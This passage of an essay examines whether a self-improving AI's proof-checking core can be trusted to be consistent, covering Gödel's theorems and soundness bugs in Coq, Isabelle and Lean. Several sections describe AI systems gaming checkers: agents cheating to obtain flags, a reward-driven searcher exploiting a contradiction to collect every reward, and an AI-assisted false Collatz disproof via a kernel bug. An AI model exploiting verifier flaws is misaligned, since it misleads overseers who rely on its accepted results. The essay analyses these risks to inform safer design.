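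In a language with ten equally likely instructions, each extra instruction makes a technique ten times less probable, and the search takes about ten times longer to reach it. If one program takes two instructions to write and another takes 42, the search reaches the first about 10^40 times sooner. A real improvement to a learning algorithm is unlikely to be among the shortest programs that fit into switchprog, so the machine would probably install a few meaningless bits instead. If these overwrote the searcher, the machine could not try again.

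In a mailing-list discussion of the Gödel machine, Ben Goertzel suggested that an inconsistent or paraconsistent AI would not miss improvements merely because its axioms could not prove them, though he saw obvious risks. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, replied that an inconsistent system can prove more, since it can prove everything, but that this helps only if it tends to prove useful or true statements first. He saw no reason why it would. Schmidhuber's search order favours short proofs, but in an inconsistent system a false target theorem can have a short proof as easily as a true one.

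### A memory cell that should hold 0

The axioms do not have to contradict each other for this to happen, because a reading of the machine's own memory can contradict them.

Schmidhuber's example of an initial-state axiom gives the values of bits 7 to 9 at cycle 1 as 010, so bit 7 starts at 0. Suppose the program never writes to bit 7, but at cycle 4,000 a stray particle flips it to 1. At cycle 5,000 a proof technique reads it. The proof can then run as follows:

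1. Bit 7 held 0 at cycle 1. (initial-state axiom)
2. A bit keeps its value until an instruction writes to it. (hardware axiom)
3. No instruction writes to bit 7 before cycle 5,000. (derived from the axioms about the program)
4. Bit 7 held 0 at cycle 5,000. (from lines 1 to 3)
5. Bit 7 held 1 at cycle 5,000. (*state2theorem*)
6. Bit 7 did not hold 0 at cycle 5,000. (from line 5, since a bit has only one value at a time)
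7. Bit 7 held 0 at cycle 5,000, or Q. (from line 4, by addition)
8. Q. (from lines 6 and 7, by disjunctive syllogism)

Line 4, which the machine deduced, contradicts line 5, which it observed. Line 5 is true. The error is in line 2, which describes ideal hardware. The test at the start of *state2theorem* does not prevent this contradiction, because bit 7 stays at 1 while the machine reads it.

Even without faulty hardware, any false axiom about the machine or its surroundings can cause such a clash once the system observes something that the axiom excludes. In the merge-sort example, the axioms treated the machine's integers as if they had no upper limit. Those axioms were false but consistent, and for a program that only reasons they might stay consistent. But if the program runs the routine on a very long list and reads the result, it will find that two positive numbers have a negative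 sum. The axioms rule that out, so adding this observation to them produces a contradiction.

The machine cannot reliably reject every reading that contradicts its axioms, because it cannot work out all their consequences before it accepts an input. It can easily catch a clash as direct as the one between lines 4 and 5, but another reading might contradict a theorem that takes a billion steps to derive. Error-correcting memory makes bit flips rarer but doesn't rule them out. The designer could also weaken line 2, so that a bit has only a very high probability of keeping its value. A reading of a flipped bit would then be improbable but not contradictory. However, proofs about the machine's future would have to account for those probabilities, and fewer rewrites would have a provable advantage.

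### A contradiction that nobody has found

A system is inconsistent if a proof of a contradiction exists, even if nobody ever finds it. The damage starts only when the searcher finds one within its time and memory limits. Until then, the core approves rewrites based on ordinary proofs, and nobody can tell from its behaviour that anything is wrong.

Deriving one contradiction proves that a system is inconsistent, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the system consistent, because the next candidate might succeed. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe this asymmetry in general terms. A true statement that something exists, such as a proof or a way to break into a program, has a finite witness that a checker can verify. A statement that no such thing exists covers infinitely many cases, and only a proof can establish it. They show that the asymmetry remains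 even with a better "proposer", the program that suggests candidates. A better proposer changes the order in which candidates arrive, so it finds more of the existing answers within a given budget. But if no algorithm can decide the question in general, there will always be infinitely many problems on which the proposer stops without finding an answer that exists.

A better proposer can also find a proof of a contradiction. Suppose that in the ten-instruction language the shortest technique for a valid, useful rewrite has 15 instructions, and the shortest one that exploits a contradiction has 18. If both take about the same time to run, the search reaches the valid one roughly 1,000 times sooner, and the machine makes a good change. But if that change makes the searcher 1,000 times faster, it can now reach the contradiction in about the time it originally needed to find the valid rewrite.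 Self-improvement therefore brings hidden contradictions within reach, and a long record of good rewrites is weak evidence that there are none.

Rewarding a searcher for finding proofs increases the risk. A technique that uses a contradiction can prove every statement, true or false, with only the last few lines changed, while a legitimate technique usually works for only a few related theorems. A searcher that trains on 1,000 statements might be able to prove 300 of them legitimately. Once it finds the contradiction, it can collect all 1,000 rewards, and the training will favour whatever produced them. Ambitious targets increase the risk further, because if a legitimate proof is very long or does not exist, the searcher is likely to find only a proof that uses the contradiction.

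AI agents have already behaved in a similar way outside mathematics. In July 2026 OpenAI tested agents on hacking tasks where the goal was to obtain a "flag". Kang and Kim recount OpenAI's report that most of the agents got the flag by cheating. They argue that searching for software exploits and searching for proofs use the same loop, in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a mechanical check filters them. If so, a model that becomes good at finding proofs may well become good at finding flaws in whatever checks them. The cheating is suggestive evidence for this, but the agents' tasks already involved breaking into software.

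### Logics that failed and logics that have lasted

Several respected logicians have published formal systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* in 1893. One of its axioms, Basic Law V, in effect gave every condition a class containing exactly the things that meet it. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. That class is a member of itself exactly if it is not, which is a contradiction. The second volume was already in press, and Frege added a repair in an appendix. Logicians later showed that the repaired system is also contradictory if at least two objects exist.

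Alonzo Church published a new logic in 1932 and revised it in 1933. It let any function take any function as input, including itself, and its rules of logic were too strong to be consistent with this. His students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser derived a contradiction in the system in 1935. Church kept the part that dealt only with functions, which became the lambda calculus and later a model for many programming languages.

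The axioms in the first edition of W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940) let a condition define a set even if the condition referred to all classes, including those too large to be sets. By 1942 Rosser had derived a known paradox about the ordering of all orderings from these axioms. Hao Wang found a repair, which Quine adopted in the 1951 edition.

In 1971, Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, which therefore belonged to itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972 that this leads to a contradiction, and Martin-Löf removed the type from his theory. Coq and Lean, two of the most widely used proof checkers, avoid the problem by sorting types into levels called universes, so a type of types is always one level above its members.

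These errors were not obvious, since experts in logic made them while trying to avoid paradoxes, or in Frege's case before anyone knew the danger. The contradictions also did not make the systems useless before anyone found them. Later logicians recovered most of Frege's results about arithmetic from a weaker principle without the flaw. But Frege was looking for truths about numbers and would have noticed if a proof had led to an absurd result, whereas a core that accepts whatever passes the checker would accept that result.

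The standard systems of mathematics have a much better record. No one has found a contradiction in Peano arithmetic or in ZFC, the usual set theory. Peano arithmetic is the modern version of the axioms for the natural numbers that Giuseppe Peano published in 1889, and ZFC goes back to Ernst Zermelo's axioms of 1908 and additions from the 1920s. In 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, but Terence Tao and others found an error within days and Nelson withdrew the claim.

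This record is good evidence. The four systems that failed all did so within ten years of publication, while thousands of mathematicians have relied on Peano arithmetic and ZFC for about a century. If either contains a contradiction, it is probably much harder to find than Russell's. But mathematicians have searched only at human speed, and a reasoning core would also need new axioms about hardware, sensors, rewards and the environment, which would be as untested as Frege's system was in 1893. The four failures do not show how often new systems fail, because nobody has counted the ones that survived.

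### Fifty-six critical bugs in Coq

A consistent formal system still needs a program to check its proofs. In Lean and similar systems, a small component called the kernel does the final check. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, defines a soundness bug as a kernel error that lets it accept false statements, and describes such bugs as rare but not nonexistent. Anyone who can exploit one can get the kernel to certify a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition, and then a proof of any statement by explosion.

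Coq's developers, who renamed it Rocq in 2025, keep a public list of known critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*. It covers bugs found since version 8.0, released in 2004. The copy distributed with version 8.20.0, from 2024, has 56 entries, or nearly three a year, and six were still unfixed at the time. The count includes some bugs with no known exploit and some from before version 8.0.

Many of the causes are mundane. One component confused the cases of a type that had more than 256. Another could give two Coq names the same translation in the programming language OCaml, which made True and False identical. Seven of the fixed bugs concern universes, the mechanism that prevents the paradox found in Martin-Löf's first type theory. An indexing error stayed in the code from May 2006 until January 2014. A few entries record clashes between principles rather than programming mistakes. For instance,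 the axioms for real numbers in Coq's library contradicted an optional feature of its logic.

Version 8.20 introduced another bug, which the developers fixed in Rocq 9.2.0. According to VulnCheck's security advisory *rocq prover before guard checker accepts non terminating fixpoint*, the program accepted a definition that never finishes computing, which produced a number n equal to n + 1. It follows that 0 = 1, and from that any statement can be proved. The proof needed no extra axioms or unsafe settings, and the command that lists a proof's assumptions reported none.

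These bugs seem to have done mathematics little harm. Where Coq's developers estimated the risk, they often wrote that nobody was likely to trigger the bug by chance, or that an attacker would have to craft a special file. They thought a user could exploit one of the bugs by mistake. Makarius, a leading developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote on a mailing list that he routinely saw genuine breakdowns of the logic on other projects' lists, including Coq's, "without much excitement about it".

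A designer of a self-improving AI has more reason to worry. In the earlier calculation, the chance of surviving every rewrite depended on q, the chance of a flaw in the core, and s, the chance of surviving despite one. One of the unfixed bugs, in how Coq handles names, has a known exploit and dates from what the developers call "a long time ago". For the versions of Coq that contained it, q was 1, so the chance of survival depended only on s. For human mathematicians, s is close to 1, because they want a real proof and have no reason to look for flaws in the checker. For a searcher that earns rewards for accepted proofs, s could be much lower.

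### Circular definitions in Isabelle/HOL

Isabelle/HOL is a version of Isabelle that uses higher-order logic. In *A consistent foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, Kunčar and Popescu (2019) point out that logicians widely believe this logic is consistent and can prove this in set theory. The contradictions came from definitions. A definition should be a harmless abbreviation, but Isabelle/HOL lets users give one name different meanings for different types, and this feature had repeatedly produced contradictions.

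Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu presented a proof of False in Isabelle2014 at a conference in 2015. Definitions can become circular if, for example, a user defines a type T that has exactly one element if a constant c is true and more than one if c is false, and then defines c to be true exactly if T has more than one element. If c is true, T has both exactly one element and more than one. If c is false, T has more than one element, which makes c true. Each definition looks acceptable alone, and Isabelle can detect the circle only if it tracks how constants depend on types as well as how types depend on constants.

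Kunčar and Popescu worked out which combinations of definitions are safe and wrote a patch that allows only those. With this patch, which accompanies *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, Isabelle2014 no longer accepts their proof of False.

A self-improving AI would face the same hazard if it introduced new concepts. A careless mechanism for adding definitions could later make the system inconsistent, even if its axioms and rules never changed and experts had examined them for years.

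### Soundness bugs in Lean in 2025 and 2026

Lean is the most relevant case for AI, because developers now use it to check proofs that language models write. In October 2025, Irving (2025) reported a contradiction in a release candidate of version 4.25.0. Lean can calculate a value in its kernel, or it can run compiled code and accept the result. For the largest 64-bit number, the kernel returned 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the compiled code returned 1. Together, the two results proved that these numbers are equal, and Irving used that equality to derive False. As in the memory-cell example, a deduced value conflicted with an observed one. Another developer announced a fix within five hours.

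*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that relying on compiled code in this way means trusting Lean's entire compiler as well as its kernel. It also describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let an automatic search command report success although the kernel had not checked a proof in the normal way. The bug is serious if a training process rewards such reports, and the paper recommends the strictest available checks wherever proofs serve as a reward signal in reinforcement learning.

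In the summer of 2026 the bugs reached the kernel itself. Between 22 July and 14 September, four Lean releases fixed eight soundness bugs, counting each bug once:

| Version | Date | Soundness bugs fixed | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | 1 | Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | 1 | Ramana Kumar found it and Kiran Gopinathan reported it |
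| 4.33.0 | 10 August | 3 more | The release notes name no finder |
| 4.34.0 | 14 September | 3 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported them after tests with internal models |

The bugs varied in seriousness. A malicious program could exploit the bug that Hulin found only by running in the same process as the kernel, where, according to Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.32.1, it would have had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. That bug did not affect users who checked suspect proofs with comparator, a separate tool that Lean's developers recommend for the purpose. The bug that Kumar found affected even those users, as did one of the three further bugs in Lean's (2026) list for version 4.33.0.

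Kumar's discovery became public on 25 July, when he published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance and that relied on the kernel bug. The conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for decades, is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers released a fix an hour after his report. An AI system had thus helped to get a false theorem accepted by exploiting a flaw in a checker.

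OpenAI's models found the three errors in version 4.34.0 during adversarial testing, in which they looked for flaws on purpose. In one case, the kernel's answer to a question could depend on which questions it had answered before. In another, a 32-bit counter could pass its limit and wrap round, like the list positions in the merge-sort example. According to Lean's (2026) notes for this version, all three errors require deliberately constructed input, and they matter to people who check proofs from an untrusted source, not to those who check only their own work. They therefore matter for a core that lets an untrusted searcher submit proofs to a trusted checker. The tests show that current models can find such inputs, but not that a model trained only to prove theorems would find them by itself.

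Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying a tick beside a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The fault was in a routine for cutting up text and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits researchers found it while testing GPT-5.6 on code review.

One defence is to run every proof through a second checker that other people wrote. Work on such a checker can also expose errors in the original. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a version of Lean's checker written in Lean, with a partial proof that it is correct, and the work revealed one soundness bug in the original. An independent checker called nanoda caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from one of the flaws in Lean 4.34.0, but it accepted the false proof based on another flaw.

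Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false disproof of Collatz also passed nanoda. Nanoda did not have the same bug as Lean, but Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.32.2 explain that a single proof could exploit Lean's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated. If two checkers each missed one false proof in 100, independently and at random, both would miss only one in 10,000, but that calculation does not hold for a searcher that keeps trying until both accept, because it is looking for the proofs that both miss.

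## What can be proved about a core's consistency

A second checker guards against errors in code, but not against axioms that contradict each other. A designer would therefore like to prove, before switching the core on, that its formal system is consistent. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a core with ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this itself.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel showed how to express the consistency of a formal system T as a statement about numbers. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so it can be coded as a number, just as a text file on a disk is one long binary number. A calculation can then check whether a number n codes a valid proof of 0 = 1 in T, just as it can check whether n is prime. Because of explosion, a system that contains arithmetic is inconsistent if and only if it proves 0 = 1. Logicians therefore express T's consistency as Con(T), the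 statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T) if it meets three conditions:

- A program can list T's axioms.
- T contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs.
- T is consistent.

Any core has axioms that a program can list, because its checker has to recognise them. (The collection of all true statements about numbers is consistent, but no program can list it, so no checker could use it.) A core normally contains enough arithmetic too, because it has to prove things about programs. Kang and Kim point out that this holds for any theory in which people write safety proofs, including Lean's type theory.

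"Enough arithmetic" has an exact meaning. Write Prov(A) for the arithmetical statement that T proves A. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives the usual requirements:

- (D1) If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- (D2) T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
- (D3) T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

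D1 holds because checking a proof is a calculation, and T can reproduce any calculation. Peano arithmetic meets all three requirements, and so do much weaker systems.

Gödel constructed a sentence G for which T proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)". Roughly, he took a formula about what happens when a formula's code is put into that same formula, and then put in its own code. A program that reconstructs its own text uses the same trick. The rest of the argument takes five steps:

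1. Suppose T proves G. By D1, T also proves Prov(G).
2. Since T proves that G is equivalent to not Prov(G), it proves not Prov(G) as well, and so contradicts itself. Hence, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only elementary reasoning about proofs, and D2 and D3 let T repeat that reasoning. So T proves "if Con(T), then not Prov(G)".
4. Because not Prov(G) is equivalent to G, T proves "if Con(T), then G".
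5. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

### Why the missing proof would be worth little

A core's proof of its own consistency would give a designer no reason to trust the core, because an inconsistent core can produce one too. In Yudkowsky's example, an inconsistent logic easily proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If the core's axioms can be listed mechanically and include enough arithmetic, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that only an inconsistent core could produce such a proof.

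Designers do lose the ability to prove a strong core consistent using only a small, uncontroversial part of it. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to justify the powerful parts of mathematics in this way, by simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols. But if T cannot prove Con(T), neither can any weaker system whose theorems T includes.

### A consistent core that proves a falsehood

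Let PA be Peano arithmetic, and let PA* be PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent", the negation of Con(PA). If PA is consistent, PA* is also consistent, even though its extra axiom is false. If PA* were inconsistent, PA could disprove the extra axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

PA* can prove that a proof of 0 = 1 exists and still be consistent because it does not specify which number codes that proof. For each particular number n, a calculation shows that n does not code such a proof, and PA* proves that too. Grobner shows that all these statements together are consistent with the extra axiom. They are all true in a *non-standard model*, a structure that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2, and so on. One of these extra elements serves as the code for the supposed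 proof.

A core that used PA* could install a sorting routine that never finishes. Suppose the routine first searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and runs merge sort on its input only after finding one. PA* proves that the search ends, and therefore that the routine returns a correctly sorted list for every input. If that theorem is all the core must prove before installing the routine, it will install it, and the routine will search forever.

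Kang and Kim explain that a consistent system with basic arithmetic cannot prove a false statement that something never happens, as long as a finite calculation can check each case. Suppose a core proves that a program never sends the command to open a valve, but the program does send it at some step on some input. The core can reproduce that run step by step and so prove that the program sends the command, which makes the core inconsistent. Logicians call statements of this form Π₁, and a designer can trust a core's proofs of them if the core is consistent.

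The target theorem in the sorting example set no time limit, so it was not of this form. If it had required a sorted list within n² steps for every list of n items, a consistent PA* could not have proved it for the endless search. Consistency can therefore give a designer considerably more assurance if the target theorem includes explicit bounds.

This works for statements about code, but it does not help with the Gödel machine's target theorem, which concerns expected reward and rests on axioms about an environment. Even for code, the specification and the model of the program have to be right.

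### Borrowing a proof from another theory

The core cannot prove its own consistency. Another theory can prove it, but then people have to trust that theory. The best-known example is the proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published in 1936 and revised in 1938.

Gentzen's proof depends on a type of countdown. A simple example uses pairs of whole numbers, where each move either lowers the second number or lowers the first and replaces the second with a number of any size. From (2, 5), the countdown could go to (2, 0) and then to (1, 1,000,000). Nobody can say in advance how long it will last, but it has to end, because the first number can fall only twice. Ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers, measure such countdowns. The ordinal ω comes directly after all the finite numbers, ω² measures countdowns on pairs, ω³ measures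 those on triples, and the towers ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on measure much more complicated ones. The first ordinal above all these towers is ε₀.

Gentzen assigned to each proof in arithmetic an ordinal below ε₀. He gave a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If a proof of a contradiction existed, repeating the procedure would produce a countdown of ordinals that never ends. So if every countdown below ε₀ ends, arithmetic is consistent.

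Apart from that principle, the argument needs only very simple arithmetic, much weaker than PA. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, recalls a related result of Gentzen's: PA proves the corresponding induction principle for each ordinal below ε₀ taken separately. PA cannot prove the principle for ε₀ itself, because it would then prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. Accepting Gentzen's proof requires believing that these countdowns always end. Most mathematicians believe this, and the proof gives some independent support for PA's consistency because the principle is a different idea from PA's own axioms. It does not convince everyone; Edward Nelson still called PA's consistency an open problem after withdrawing his claim that PA is inconsistent.

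The standard proof that ZFC is consistent assumes that an *inaccessible cardinal* exists. Set theorists picture sets as appearing in stages, with each stage adding every set whose members have already appeared. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size κ, larger than that of the whole numbers, that ZFC's methods of building bigger sets cannot produce from smaller ones. If such a κ exists, the sets that appear before stage κ satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so they form a model of it. A system with a model is consistent, because everything the system proves is true in the model and a contradiction cannot be true.

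ZFC can be proved consistent by assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists. To trust the proof, you have to believe that assumption, or at least that ZFC remains consistent when it is added. Consistency is enough because Con(ZFC) is a Π₁ statement, and any Π₁ statement proved by a consistent extension of ZFC is true. But either belief is stronger than the claim that ZFC is consistent, so the proof should not persuade anyone who doubts ZFC. Proofs of this kind are more useful for connecting a new system to an old one. Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every finite n. Anyone who doubts the consistency of that logic must therefore also doubt a theory that set theorists have studied for decades.

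Relative proofs also need updating when the system changes or an error is found. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that Lean 4 added features that his earlier proof does not directly cover. It also reports an error in a technical lemma that the earlier work used to show that an expression has essentially only one type. The consistency result still holds because he had another way to construct the model, but a proof that the checker is correct will need some form of that lemma.

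A designer could treat a core's hardware axioms in the same way. If they describe a well-defined imaginary computer, the designer can construct that computer inside arithmetic or set theory, and the axioms then add no contradiction of their own. This would rule out clashes such as two incompatible descriptions of the same instruction, but a later reading could still contradict the axioms, for example if a memory bit has flipped.

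### Willard's systems, which give up multiplication

Some systems with too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply can prove their own consistency. Dan Willard, a logician and computer scientist, designed a family of them. They treat addition as *total*, meaning that any two numbers have a sum. They do not prove that any two numbers have a product, although they can state and use facts about the products that do exist.

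The restriction exists, roughly, because multiplication produces large numbers much faster than addition does. Starting from 2, ten doublings by addition give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with 309 digits. Gödel's argument requires a system to reason about proofs built from other proofs, and the codes for these proofs are enormous numbers. A system that cannot prove that such large numbers exist cannot carry out step 3. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, notes that two of his exceptions to Gödel's theorem no longer hold once the system assumes that multiplication is total.

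Whether a system can prove its own consistency also depends on the permitted style of proof. Ordinary proofs can establish a lemma once and reuse it, which logicians call a cut. Willard's results cover styles that limit or forbid cuts, where proofs can be far longer. One of his systems can prove its own consistency for Herbrand-style proofs, but no consistent extension of the same axioms can do so for semantic tableaux, whose proofs are sometimes exponentially shorter. In these results, *consistent* means only that no proof in the restricted style ends in a contradiction. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) gives other examples of systems that prove their own consistency only in such a limited sense.

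Each of Willard's systems can prove its own consistency in one line, because one of its axioms amounts to "no proof from these axioms, including this one, ends in a contradiction". Anyone can add an axiom like this to any system, but adding it to PA produces an inconsistent system. Willard proved, using ordinary mathematics outside his systems, that the axiom does not make them inconsistent, and a designer who trusts one of them is relying on that outside proof.

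The price is high even for the sorting program. Write f(n) for n(n − 1)/2, the number of comparisons that bubble sort makes on n items. Since

f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) = xy,

a system that could prove that f(n) exists for every n would in effect have multiplication back. A core of Willard's type could therefore not even count the comparisons for lists of arbitrary length. It could do so up to some fixed length, and real machines do have limited memory, but the designer would have to carry such limits through nearly every proof.

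### Artemov's proof that each derivation is harmless

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts Gödel's theorem but rejects the usual conclusion from it. He argues that Con(PA), the formal statement "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", differs from what Hilbert meant by consistency, which is that no actual, finite proof ends in a contradiction. In a non-standard model, Con(PA) also covers the model's extra elements, and one of these can make it false there even though no real proof corresponds to that element.

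Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, therefore replaces the single formula with a scheme, the infinite list C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. C(n) is the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. PA proves each of these by calculation, if it is consistent, so proving them one at a time shows little. Artemov asks for a *selector proof*. It consists of a program s that turns any number n into a PA-proof of C(n), together with a single PA-proof that s always succeeds:

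PA proves: for every x, s(x) codes a proof of C(x).

Given a derivation D, his program works like this:

1. It finds a number n that limits how complex the formulas in D are, measured mainly by how "for every" and "there is" alternate in them.
2. It writes down a definition of truth that works for formulas up to that complexity. Alfred Tarski showed that no single formula of arithmetic defines truth for all of arithmetic, but there is one for each n.
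3. It proves that every axiom in D is true by this definition and that the rules lead only from truths to truths, so every line of D is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by the definition, it is not a line of D.

Artemov finds selector proofs in everyday mathematics. To show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, for example, you take a given pair, calculate the coefficients of the product and prove the resulting equation for that pair. His *Provability of Consistency* (2026) concludes that systems can verify the consistency of their actual derivations from within, and that this removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying AI. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* credits him with vindicating Hilbert's programme to some extent. Grobner extends the method to set theory but does not regard it as a challenge to Gödel's theorem.

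The most damaging objection is that a selector proof also exists for systems that are plainly inconsistent. Heck (2019) gives the argument in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, and Weaver (2013) had already used it in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. For any number x, if x does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation proves C(x). If x does code one, the system is inconsistent, and explosion turns that proof into a proof of C(x). Either way C(x) has a proof, and weak arithmetic is enough to verify this. The argument works for every system with basic arithmetic, even for PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom.

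Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood him, because his paper had already dismissed this notion as inadequate. Heck answered that Artemov's only objection there was that the argument assumed PA to be sound, which Heck's version did not. In his 2026 paper, Artemov rules out the trivial selector by requiring a genuine mathematical argument that D cannot contain 0 = 1, as well as the formal proof. He adds that logicians have always made such judgments. For instance, they reject Rosser's contrived consistency formula, which many systems can prove about themselves. This is a fair reply to other logicians, but it is not much use to a core, whose checker tests only whether a proof follows the rules and would accept either selector.

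Gadsby's results show that the formal part establishes little. A system T has a selector proof of the consistency of a system W if and only if T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every system proves. Gadsby takes no position on Artemov's philosophical claim and notes that the selectors from this general result are not of the kind Artemov accepts. The same result implies that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA with Con(PA) as an added axiom, a limit Artemov acknowledges.

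The proof theorist Anton Freund objected that the scheme does not serve the main purpose of a consistency proof. The argument about the valve shows that Con(PA) implies that every Π₁ theorem of PA is true. The scheme does not support that inference inside PA, because the counterexample might be a non-standard number. In a mailing-list post also called *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2019) agreed with the mathematics but thought it "not quite relevant", since Hilbert had asked about real derivations. The inference is relevant to a core whatever Hilbert meant, because designers want consistency mainly so that they can rely on the theorems.

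Weaver describes an agent with this difficulty. It may act once it has proved that A(n) holds for every n, but it proves only that, for every n, the system proves A(n). To conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would have to assume that whatever the system proves is true, which it cannot prove. To solve this, Weaver adds a predicate meaning "assertible", or rationally justified. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem because the system cannot in general infer A from "A is assertible". The designer would therefore have to decide separately whether the agent may act on assertible statements.

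### Proofs about the checker's code

The results so far concern formal systems, not the programs that implement them. A designer also needs to know that the proof checker accepts only what the system proves, and Gödel's theorem is less of an obstacle to proving this. A program can check PA-proofs correctly whether or not PA is consistent, so PA may well be able to prove that the program is correct. A proof checker is called *verified* if somebody has proved it correct, normally with another proof assistant checking the argument.

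John Harrison made an early attempt with HOL Light, a proof assistant he had written with a kernel of only about 400 lines. In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), he used it to verify a detailed model of that kernel, and he dealt with Gödel's theorem in two ways. In HOL Light's ordinary logic, he proved that the same logic without its axiom of infinity is consistent. Then he added an axiom that supplies a much larger infinite set, and used this stronger logic to prove that the original logic is consistent. His proof covered a model of the code, not the running program, and left out the mechanism for adding definitions, the kind of mechanism that later caused trouble in Isabelle/HOL.

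Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, closes both gaps. It is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Its developers proved that any theorem Candle prints follows in the logic, and their proof covers the machine code as well as the source. They still assume a set theory with large enough sets to interpret the logic. They also rely on HOL4, the proof assistant that checked their work, and on a mathematical description of the processor.

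Relying on HOL4 means trusting another checker, but the risk is smaller because the core's searcher can exploit flaws only in Candle. It cannot change a proof about Candle that people have already finished.

*Lean4Lean* is further from that goal. The 2024 paper reports only first steps towards a proof that the checker is correct. Several basic properties of the typing rules were still conjectures, and most of the theory of inductive types, which Lean uses to define numbers and lists, was missing. Carneiro does not expect to prove the logic sound inside Lean without assumptions, because of Gödel's theorem. The checker can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, though it runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's own kernel, and *The Equational Theories Project* used it as a second check on its results. Its code closely follows the kernel's, and the two share most of the oddities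 Carneiro found. Because of this similarity, a completed proof would be strong evidence that the kernel is correct too, but *Lean4Lean* is less valuable as an independent check.

The corresponding project for Rocq is MetaRocq, called MetaCoq before Coq was renamed Rocq. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a formal description of Rocq's core language and a checker that they verified in Rocq itself. Their proof assumes that every computation in the core language ends. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove the assumption on its own. *Lean4Lean* notes that MetaRocq also takes as given the guard checker, which decides whether a recursive definition is acceptable. The guard checker is the component that accepted the definition with n = n + 1. A designer therefore needs to check which parts of a "verified checker" the proof covers.

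### What "guaranteed consistent" could mean

From the weakest to the strongest, a designer who calls a core "guaranteed consistent" might mean any of these:

1. **The core has proved its own consistency.** By itself this is worth nothing. If the core has ordinary arithmetic and the proof is of Con(T), it shows that the core is inconsistent. Selector proofs don't have that implication, but they exist for inconsistent systems too.
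2. **Nobody has found a contradiction.** This is good evidence for PA and ZFC, but weak evidence for a new system with axioms about hardware and rewards.
3. **The core's logic is consistent if some well-studied theory is.** Lean 3 reached this level. The proof is only as good as the other theory, and it may cease to apply when developers add features.
4. **A machine has checked such a proof, and it covers every axiom and every way of adding definitions.** For a reasoning core this would have to include the axioms about its own hardware. It would remove the kind of slip that Carneiro found in his lemma, unless the checking program had a flaw of its own.
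5. **In addition, somebody has verified the checker down to its machine code.** Candle comes closest, though its logic is for mathematics and has no axioms about sensors or rewards. This is the strongest guarantee that designers can attain. It still depends on the outside theory, the tool that checked the proof, and the hardware.

A core's consistency cannot be proved without assumptions, because every proof has to start from some. At the highest level, a designer could rely on the core's theorems about what a modelled program never does, but the core could still be wrong about whether a rewrite increases its reward.

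## Whether the core can approve a successor that uses the same logic

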